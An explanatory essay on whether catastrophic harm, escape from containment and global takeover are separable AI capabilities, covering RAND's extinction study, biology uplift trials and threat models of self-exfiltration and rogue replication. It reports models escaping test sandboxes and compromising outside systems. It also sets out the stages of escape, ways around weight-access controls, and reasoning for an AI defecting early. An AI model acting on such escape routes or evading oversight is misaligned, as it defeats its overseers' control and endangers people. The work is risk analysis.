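# Catastrophic Harm, Escape from Containment and Global Takeover: Whether an AI Could Have One Capability Without the Others

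## The three capabilities and what separating them would mean

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an AI system could do lasting damage to humanity as a whole. Much of their discussion has followed one story, in which a research group builds a machine with general intelligence and the machine improves until it is superintelligent (far better than people at nearly every intellectual task). It then escapes its creators and takes over the world. Kaj Sotala (2018) described the usual framing in roughly this way in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, and called it one of several scenarios.

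Sotala's complaint was partly about probability. Every step in a story has to happen, so a critic who doubts a single step can dismiss the whole story. Sotala looked instead for separate routes to disaster, each bad enough by itself. The older story is still current, though. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AIs that build smarter AIs, which in turn build even smarter ones, until one laboratory's system may pull far ahead of the rest.

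The story combines three claims about what an AI could do. The first is that it could cause a catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Sotala uses ten million deaths or more as the marker, and calls the position of an AI strong enough to threaten that a "major strategic advantage". The second is that it could escape, meaning that it could get past its containment (the technical and organisational limits its operators have put around it) without authorisation. An escape counts even if the system never copies itself and does not stay out. The third is that it could gain durable global control, meaning power over the world's course that it can sustain and opponents cannot reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage sufficient for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

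In the story, superintelligence supplies all these abilities together. The page on Yudkowsky and Soares's site gives thresholds little weight in arguing that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, and the order in which a system that far ahead of humanity gained its abilities may well matter little. For less capable systems, the order could matter a great deal. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter that Sotala's post introduced, argues that the capabilities needed for a catastrophe could emerge at any level of AI, from narrow, specialised systems upwards. A system between those levels and superintelligence might have one of the three capabilities without the others.

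### Models, agents, weights and sandboxes

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, text or computer code. An AI system is the model together with the interface, content filters and other software that developers usually add to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as matching or exceeding the most advanced AI that exists now, so a model that qualified a year ago may not qualify today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term to the agents and robots that developers build on frontier models.

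*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans to achieve goals, works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its surroundings, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. The three capabilities are easiest to picture in agents, but a model that only answers questions could still contribute to a catastrophe if somebody acted on its answers.

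A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that set the strength of the connections inside its network. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, making the model open-weight, while others guard them. In self-exfiltration, the most dramatic form of escape, an AI copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. This would add little if the model were open-weight, because its weights would already be public.

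A sandbox restricts a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting which files the system can access. Sandboxes can fail. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026 that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Even when a sandbox works, the model inside can still affect the outside world indirectly, because people read what it writes and may act on it.

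### Capability, propensity and access

A capability is what a system can do if it tries. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for what a system can do under ideal conditions, when someone draws out its abilities well and gives it enough resources. Propensity is what the system tends to do in real use. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code but never does so unless asked. We couldn't infer that system's usual behaviour from a test of its coding skill, or its skill from a long record of good behaviour.

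A model can therefore be dangerous without being misaligned (tending to act against its developers' intentions), as CSIS notes, because it may give a dangerous ability to someone who wants it. *PropensityBench*, a set of tests for language models, addresses the opposite concern. Most safety tests measure what a model can do now, so they miss a model that would misuse a dangerous capability once it had one, or that is already hiding one.

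Access is what people give a system to work with. Stix and colleagues divide it into affordances, which are the resources and opportunities in the system's environment, and permissions, which are the authorisations to use them. An AI that writes persuasive emails cannot send any without an email account. It may be able to read posts on a social media site but have no permission to publish one. Access can also matter more than ability. Sotala observes that someone authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

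Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all be met for severe cases of loss of control, when humans can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, likewise treats both capability and propensity as necessary. Showing that a system could cause a catastrophe is therefore not enough to predict that it will.

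Capability is harder to separate from access than from propensity, because escape consists in obtaining access that the operators meant to withhold. Suppose a model could plan an attack that would kill millions, but it runs in a sandbox with no outside connection. Under ideal conditions, with the resources it needs, it has the capability to cause a catastrophe. With the access it actually has, it has that capability only if it can get out or persuade somebody to help. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that future systems will persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the limits unaided. Anyone who claims that catastrophe does or doesn't require escape therefore has to say what access the system had to begin with.

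### Necessary, sufficient, separable

The dispute over whether an AI could have one of the three capabilities without the others is about necessary and sufficient conditions. Suppose a woman has to be at the office by nine. Waking up is necessary but not sufficient, because she still has to travel. Catching the eight o'clock bus is sufficient if it runs on time and stops at the office door, but it isn't necessary if she owns a bicycle. In the single story, escape is like waking up, because no AI can take over without it. But escape might turn out to be more like the bus, one of several ways to take over.

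In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but good enough safety measures might also control an unaligned system. They also draw eight properties from published threat models and treat them as necessary for loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (making and maintaining running copies of itself without human help). Bengio and colleagues, however, report that experts do not agree on the combination or level of capabilities required. Stix and colleagues found researchers divided over whether a system must be able to copy itself, even to pose the dangers usually classed as replication risks.

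A claim that two capabilities are "separable" can be true in one sense of the word and false in another. Two capabilities are separable in concept when someone can describe one without mentioning the other. Catastrophe, escape and control are all separable in this sense. We can define escape without mentioning deaths, and catastrophe without mentioning who governs afterwards. But this is a weak kind of separability, since people can describe many things that never occur.

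The three capabilities are separable in practice if a real system could have one without another, which depends on facts about how AI systems acquire their abilities. One skill may serve several ends. Bengio and colleagues include planning and carrying out long tasks despite obstacles in their list of relevant capabilities, and it is hard to think of a serious escape, attack or seizure of power that would not draw on that skill. If the three capabilities depend mostly on such general skills, they might increase together in every system anyone builds, however distinct their definitions.

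Capabilities are separable in testing if evaluators can measure one alone and regulators can set a rule on it alone. Capabilities that are separable in testing may not be separable in practice. Height and weight, for example, rise together in children but can be measured separately. Conversely, two abilities may be separate in real systems even though no test isolates either. Voudouris (2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are properties a thing has even when it isn't showing them, as a vase is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. The paper argues that prevailing evaluation practice fails to measure these dispositions.

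Uuk and colleagues rated the quality of evidence in 19 studies, one property at a time, and acknowledge that they did not model how the properties work jointly. The two studies on autonomous replication had opposing results, and they rated that evidence "speculative". The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. They also suggest that responsible research may never produce a realistic test for the most dangerous properties, a limit that would apply to newer systems too. Nobody can let an AI try to take over the world to see whether it succeeds, so any test for global control can cover only parts of the task.

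### The eight combinations

If a system either has or lacks each of the three capabilities, there are eight possible combinations. Each one raises its own question.

| Catastrophic harm | Escape | Durable global control | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | How could a developer establish that a system has none of the three? |
| Yes | No | No | Could a system cause a catastrophe though it could neither leave its containment nor rule afterwards? |
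| No | Yes | No | Could a system get out and then be unable to do much with its freedom? |
| No | No | Yes | Could a system hold lasting power over the world while unable to break out or to kill on a large scale? |
| Yes | Yes | No | Could a system escape and devastate the world, yet be unable to take or keep control of it? |
| Yes | No | Yes | Could a system that cannot break its containment still be able to devastate the world and to govern it? |
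| No | Yes | Yes | Could a system escape and take lasting control without the means to cause a catastrophe? |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Must the full set arrive at once, or could a system acquire it piece by piece? |

If one capability requires another, some of these rows are empty. If no system could cause a catastrophe without also being able to escape, the two rows with harm and no escape are empty. If any system able to control the world could also kill ten million people, the two rows with control and no harm are empty too. The four remaining rows form a ladder: no dangerous capability, escape alone, escape with catastrophic harm, and all three. This ladder is roughly the single story in logical form, and one realistic example in any of the four empty rows would disprove it.

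The rows describe abilities, and events are weaker evidence of ability than they seem. An AI that caused a disaster from inside its sandbox might have been able to leave but had no need to. "Yes" and "no" are also simplifications. Sotala points out that how much skill in biological attack amounts to a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Whether a system can escape likewise depends on who built the sandbox.

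### What depends on the answer

Developers and governments increasingly tie their precautions to capability thresholds, stated levels of capability at which a system requires added safeguards or a halt. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast these with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might say that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled. A capability threshold is a stand-in for risk, and it works only if the chosen capability goes along with the harm. If the three capabilities arrived in a fixed order, starting with escape, a developer could treat the ability to escape as an early warning for the rest. If they can arrive separately, a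 system could fail every escape test and still be able to cause a catastrophe, so each capability would need its own trigger. Even separate triggers might not be enough, because, as Stix and colleagues point out, thresholds for individual capabilities do not usually allow for several of them adding up.

Separating the capabilities also bears on whether containing a system is enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people may be able to manage even a very capable system if they test it, limit what it is allowed to do, watch it and can step in, all to a standard that suits how they use it. The paper expresses this as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the AI's consequential capabilities in a particular deployment at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to constrain it. The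 paper concedes that the two terms have no common scale, so the subtraction is only a way of thinking, but it does make clear that capability alone does not determine how dangerous a system is. However, a sandbox adds to C_control(t) only for harms that have to get through it.

An AI might be able to cause some kinds of harm without escaping containment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers an automated AI researcher of the kind leading companies hope to build, which could design new models and improve the alignment of its successors. If it were misaligned, it could use the autonomy, access and resources its employers had given it to influence later generations of AI. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong and whose human colleagues will not risk their jobs by ignoring it.

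## The capability to cause a catastrophe or extinction

An AI that could kill ten million people would meet Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, yet more than 99.8 percent of humanity would survive. Killing everyone would be far harder and may require abilities that a smaller catastrophe does not. Whether an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to escape containment or take over the world therefore depends on the size of the catastrophe.

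### Three levels of harm

The figure of ten million deaths is one convention among others. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might end humanity, gives two thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it causes ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, today more than 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people by a common estimate, so it meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second. Under the dollar threshold, a disaster that kills few people can also count as a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that ruins much of the world economy.

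Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a wider category, because it also includes any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) takes two examples from Toby Ord in which people survive, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. To cause such a collapse, an AI would have to destroy a great deal, and it might not survive its own attack. Imposing a permanent dictatorship might involve killing few people, but the AI would need durable global control. Some forms of existential catastrophe therefore have more to do with control than with destruction, so the category isn't simply a halfway point between ten million deaths and extinction.

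Public estimates of the danger tend not to separate these levels. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several people's "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or some other doomsday. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, Elon Musk about 20 percent, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton between 10 and 20 percent, though Hinton calls such figures wild guesses. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people could give the same number and disagree about whether anyone would survive.

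### Crucial capabilities

According to Sotala, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and several other works argue that a general AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. Sotala agrees that this extreme case deserves study. But superintelligence matters to the argument only because it is assumed to include whatever mental abilities a takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were mediocre at everything else and nobody would call it superintelligent. Sotala calls the abilities needed for a takeover "crucial capabilities".

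The same reasoning applies to lesser harms, which presumably require fewer abilities. Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which could each let an AI do major damage, and expects that there are other such abilities. This gives Sotala an answer to critics who dismiss superintelligence on the ground that intelligence has many dimensions. Even if it does, an AI that is far ahead of people in one dimension and behind them in most others might still be able to do major damage.

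An AI may need broad competence to cause a catastrophe. A cyberattack that did lasting damage across the world would probably take long-range planning and some understanding of how societies repair themselves, as well as skill at cyberwarfare. If every crucial capability depends on such competence, narrow systems that could cause a catastrophe will be rare. Sotala shows that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, but only evidence from real systems could show how far below superintelligence the danger begins.

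Sotala's term "major strategic advantage" is meant to cover AIs in this middle range, which may be able to cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world. If an AI launched an attack that killed most of humanity but also wrecked the machines it ran on, it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, because it would not have gained control of the world. Anyone watching only for AIs capable of world domination would have overlooked it.

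### Why an AI might act too soon

According to Sotala, competition could lead an AI to attack before it was strong enough to win. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the better its chances become, but the more likely the other is to move first. If p(t) is the chance that an attempt launched at time t would succeed, and q(t) is the chance that no rival has won by then, the best time to act is when p(t) × q(t) is highest.

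Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt today has a 10 percent chance of success and an attempt in a year would have a 60 percent chance, but a rival is 90 percent likely to win within the year. Waiting then gives the AI only a 6 percent chance of success (0.6 × 0.1), so it does better to act today, even with a 90 percent chance of failure.

The harm from a failed takeover attempt depends on how strong the AI already is. A weak system might only break into a few companies' networks before somebody shut it down. A system with a major strategic advantage could fail to take over and still kill hundreds of millions of people. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many developers build prototypes that do not share human values. Many of these prototypes defect even though they expect to lose, because each thinks another may be more capable. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain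 them.

An AI might also defect with a smaller aim, such as gaining enough independence to resist a takeover by a stronger AI. Even then, the harm could grow. Sotala points out that one catastrophe could help bring about an existential one by weakening institutions and making planning and cooperation harder, which would leave the world less able to cope with the next AI that got out of control.

The argument assumes that each AI cares which of them ends up in charge and regards a rival's victory as about as bad as its own defeat. Two AIs with similar goals, or with a way to strike a bargain that both could trust, would have less reason to hurry. But the argument doesn't require either AI to be superintelligent, and the pressure to hurry is greatest on the system that expects others to overtake it.

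### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon began from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. The team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and a catastrophe that left survivors did not count. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

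Nuclear war fitted the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team considered governments that put AI into their launch decisions, AI that deceived the people in charge of the weapons, and AI that took control of them without authorisation. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

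Pandemics were harder to dismiss. Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99 percent of people. In a world of eight billion, the number of survivors would be

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000,

and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 alive, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994 percent. It would also have to reach everybody. If one person in ten thousand managed to avoid it, 800,000 people would live even if it killed everyone it infected.

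The survivors would be spread thinly, with an average of one in a town of 10,000, so their total number is less reassuring than it looks. The RAND team acknowledges that a small population living through the collapse of society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction might come later. It also acknowledges that an attacker could combine several methods, none of which would then have to be as lethal. Vermeer believes that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, so the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether engineered pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

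The team judged that people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But the report calls deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team was unsure what an AI would contribute to such heating. The study therefore gave the hypothesis less support than the headlines might suggest, since only the nuclear war scenario clearly fit it.

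The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection until it was too late;
4. the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

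Of RAND's four conditions, the objective is a propensity, and the other three are capabilities that overlap heavily with escape and control. An AI in a working sandbox cannot run a chemical plant unless somebody gives it access. An AI hiding a long project from everyone who might stop it would have to evade oversight throughout. An AI that could carry on after its maintainers had died would be close to what some researchers call self-sufficient. A system that met all of RAND's conditions would therefore be close to durable global control, but it could still fall short, since it might hold the key systems just long enough to use them and have nobody left to rule.

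A catastrophe on Sotala's scale requires much less of an AI than extinction does. A human user could supply the objective and people could do the physical work, so the AI would need neither its own objective nor control of physical systems. It also wouldn't need to manage without human maintainers, because after ten million deaths there would still be around eight billion people to keep the electricity on. So on RAND's account, extinction is harder to separate from escape and control than catastrophe is.

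RAND's fourth condition, that the AI be able to survive without people, is open to doubt, however. The case for it is clearest for a pandemic, where the AI would have to pursue the last isolated communities after the infrastructure it ran on had begun to fail. Potent greenhouse gases, by contrast, can stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on heating the planet whether or not the AI was still running. For the geoengineering scenario, The Sociable reports only three minimum requirements: large-scale manufacture, concealment and the objective of causing extinction. If that list is right, an AI might be able to cause human extinction without being able to survive it.

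The second condition may become easier to meet. An AI can act on the physical world through people or robots, and the RAND team thought that spreading a pathogen without human help would require generally capable robots. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND researchers raise the possibility that a hostile AI will need only a software update to take control of millions of robots already in use.

### Objections to the RAND study

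Critics object that the study considered only nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to these routes. They also doubt that anyone can predict the methods of something far more intelligent than humans. One reply is that RAND limited its scope on purpose. Another is that a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools however clever it was, so people who think the list is too short should name a missing route.

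The reply's demand for evidence is fair, because an appeal to methods that nobody can imagine could be used to reject any analysis, including a reassuring one that was correct. But the hypothesis was about every scenario that anyone could describe, so three unconvincing scenarios don't prove it, and a single convincing one would refute it. Sotala gave a similar list of crucial capabilities and assumed that it was incomplete.

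The critics also object that an AI would not have to kill everyone directly. Conquerors seldom kill a whole population to make it surrender. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand people in a country of about nine million, and the Dutch army capitulated almost at once. An AI that had forced humanity to surrender could cause extinction later, by any means it chose, over centuries if necessary. Defenders of the study answer that this changes the subject from extinction to loss of control.

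RAND and the critics are closer than they seem, because on both views extinction depends on something like control. RAND holds that an AI would need a large measure of control over physical systems to kill everyone, and the critics hold that control is the easiest way to do so. Neither argument implies that an AI would need such control to kill ten million people.

### The world's defences

Whether an AI can cause a catastrophe depends on how well the world can respond as well as on the AI's skill. A disease in which each patient infects three others dies out once vaccines, isolation and other measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. An AI that helped somebody start such an outbreak might therefore cause a catastrophe if the world responded slowly, but only a brief emergency if it was prepared. If governments let their disease surveillance decay, an AI that previously couldn't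 cause a catastrophe could gain that capability without any change to the AI itself.

For the same reason, people can raise the level of skill required without changing AI. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not the threat came from an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises about government preparedness for advanced AI. The proposed measures include early warning systems for biological threats and better monitoring of the spread of dangerous capabilities.

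AI can strengthen defences too, though perhaps not fast enough. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that attackers generally have the advantage. If a malicious user released a deadly pathogen, an advanced AI could speed up vaccine development, but producing a vaccine would still take a long time, and many people would die in the meantime. Early detection and isolation would matter more in the first weeks, and they depend at least as much on public health services as on AI.

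Sotala believes that measures such as vaccines and early warning could work against an AI with a major strategic advantage, even if they would be useless against a superintelligence. This is a practical reason to distinguish the two cases, since someone who considers only superintelligence may conclude that such measures are pointless.

### How much current AI helps with biological harm

Axios reported in September 2026 that AI could not yet cause doomsday by itself. It would first have to become far better at carrying out long plans alone, hiding its actions, escaping supervision, reaching real-world systems and stopping people from switching it off. A person misusing an AI could supply most of these abilities. The nearer danger may therefore be an AI that helps someone cause a catastrophe, which would not require the AI to escape. Researchers have measured this kind of help most closely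 in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

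Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The group with LLMs did somewhat better at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent), and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact and estimated that an LLM multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

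Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with LLMs lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that an LLM would have helped. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and a novice would have difficulty noticing these errors.

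These results are only partly reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without LLMs and 40.4 percent with them, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project, so the trial can't show that a novice could complete such a project. On the other hand, it tested only the models of mid-2025, used through a chat window by people with four hours' training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

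Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that the hands-on knowledge people usually acquire by practising alongside an expert is much of a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier create a false sense of security. One determined man's success is weak evidence of how often others would succeed, but it is a useful reminder not to rely only on averages, because a catastrophe might need only one success and the trial's participants were mostly undergraduates paid by the hour. Even among them, five completed the core tasks without an LLM.

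AI systems are also no longer limited to chat. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the trial, describes agents that may increasingly coordinate specialised biological software through whole projects, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. The trial did not test such agents, which could take over some of the work at which the novices failed.

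Trained scientists are a concern as well as novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support the development of biological weapons. McPhillips, writing for CNN, adds that the company described five cases and found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. People with far more training than the trial's participants were therefore using the models for sensitive work, and some of them had tried to hide its purpose. The figures do not show how many of the users meant harm, because biology that could support a weapon often has peaceful uses.

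SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the current risk of catastrophes substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's chemical and biological abilities. The Center for AI Safety quotes its ratings as "very low but not negligible" for known types of weapon and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel ones. Risk depends on safeguards and on how many people want to do harm, as well as on what the model can do, so a model with considerable capability could still receive a low rating.

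Anthropic's judgement of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, illustrates the difference. The company already treats it and several other Claude models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, but denies that Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, concludes that Anthropic is probably right but that the supporting evidence is thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the result may understate what the model can do.

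## The capability to escape containment

Anyone who claims that a model "can escape" has to specify how far it can get, because some escapes are much harder than others. An AI that gets out of its sandbox for a few seconds has escaped, and it might need only one clever step or one careless operator to do so. An AI that keeps ten thousand copies of itself running on other people's computers for a year has also escaped, but it has to obtain a great deal of computing power, keep it working and outlast the people who are trying to switch it off.

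### The stages of escape

A lasting escape has roughly five stages. The system crosses a technical boundary, copies its weights to outside computers, gets the copies running there, pays for and maintains them, and survives an effort to shut them down.

To cross a boundary, a system has to find a weakness in its containment or persuade someone to let it through. How hard this is depends on the boundary. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts a July 2026 case in which a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet, so the models had nothing to break through. A system that has only crossed a boundary still runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can stop it by turning them off.

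To copy out its own weights, a model needs access to them, which a running model usually lacks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI require two users to approve access to model weights, so a rogue model working through one employee's account would need a second person's approval. With an open-weight model, this stage is trivial. In either case, a person or program must then run the copied weights before they can do anything.

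Running a large model takes suitable hardware and some skill in setting it up. A model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) fills 122 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, several times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a model of that size on two specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The copy also needs a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry on with a task. Without one, it could answer questions but do little else.

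A copy that runs today may stop next week because nobody has paid for its computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that an agent can fund itself only if its expected revenue covers its costs, including computing, storage and transaction fees. For example, a copy that starts with $500, costs $50 a day to run and earns $40 a day would run out of money after 50 days. An agent could avoid paying by running on stolen computing power, but that would give the computers' owners a reason to look for it. Machines also break down and accounts expire, so even a well-funded copy needs upkeep.

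The earlier stages could all happen unnoticed, but in the last one people are trying to stop the copies. Once people know about the copies, they can close accounts, fix the weaknesses that let the copies in, disconnect machines and watch for the next attempt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no single party could enforce a shutdown everywhere once a self-sustaining population was loose. Defenders would therefore have to cooperate and their work would be slow, but the copies would still be vulnerable.

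An AI need not go through the stages in order. A rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, could operate inside the developer's own data centre without any weights leaving. A 2025 risk report by Anthropic, reviewed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treated self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment as separate risks. A system might also be able to support itself outside but be unable to get out. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines autonomous replication and adaptation partly as the ability to make money and turn it into more computing power. The definition does not require that a system be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer, since people might have made the weights available.

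Some accounts don't separate these stages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once an AI can replicate reliably, turning off servers will no longer work, and that humans could lose control permanently. This conclusion is close to true by definition if "reliably" includes hiding from investigators and resisting shutdown. But if it means only that the AI can make a working copy whenever it tries, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people might find and remove the copies faster than the AI could make them.

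### From a few copies to a large population

In November 2024 METR published the rogue replication threat model, an account of how an escape could grow into a serious threat. In this model, AI agents that nobody controls obtain money or computing power, use it to run more copies of themselves, and evade attempts to shut them down. The new copies then do the same. A large population of agents can do things that a single agent can't. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* had already pointed out that copies could speed up their own computations, improve their own tools and perhaps train more advanced successors. It also noted that even fairly crude attacks could do significant harm at a large enough scale.

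METR found no decisive barrier to this growth, but obstacles that an agent could overcome individually might still stop it in combination. An agent with an 80 percent chance of getting past each of ten independent obstacles would have only about an 11 percent chance of getting past all ten. However, an agent that survives its failures can try again, and if thousands of agents try, only a few have to succeed.

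The authors disagreed about whether minimally capable agents, those only just able to keep themselves going, would reach a dangerous scale. A little arithmetic shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose that each week a population adds new copies equal to a fraction b of its size and loses a fraction d to shutdowns, unpaid bills and breakdowns. Starting from N₀ copies, after t weeks it has

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + b − d)^t.

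If agents make new copies at a rate of 10 percent a week and lose existing ones at 8 percent, 1,000 copies become about 2,800 in a year. If the rates are swapped, only about 350 remain. For minimally capable agents, the two rates would be nearly equal, so a small improvement in the agents or in the world's defences could determine whether they spread or died out. Nobody knows either rate for real agents.

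*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) adds a complication. In its mathematical model, agents work together to break into computers, and the chance that an attempt succeeds, p(N), rises with the number of agents, N. When an attempt succeeds, each agent adds an average of κ new ones. If the population also loses a fraction d in each round, it grows when

κ × p(N) > d.

Suppose κ is 2 and the population loses 30 percent of its members each round. Ten agents with a 5 percent chance of success add only 10 percent, so the population shrinks, but a thousand agents with a 20 percent chance add 40 percent, so it grows. The population therefore has a critical size, though only if its agents collaborate, above which it can grow unchecked without any individual agent becoming more capable.

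If real agents behaved like this, both of METR's claims could be true of the same agents, since a few escaped copies would die out while a large initial group would spread. But this result depends on larger groups being better at hacking. Agents might gain much less from being in a larger group if they duplicated each other's work or if their numbers drew attention.

### Tests of separate skills

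The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured some of the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. Its researchers Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a collection of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out, installing a model on new computers and staying there for long periods. Models attempt the tasks in sandboxes, with simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible.

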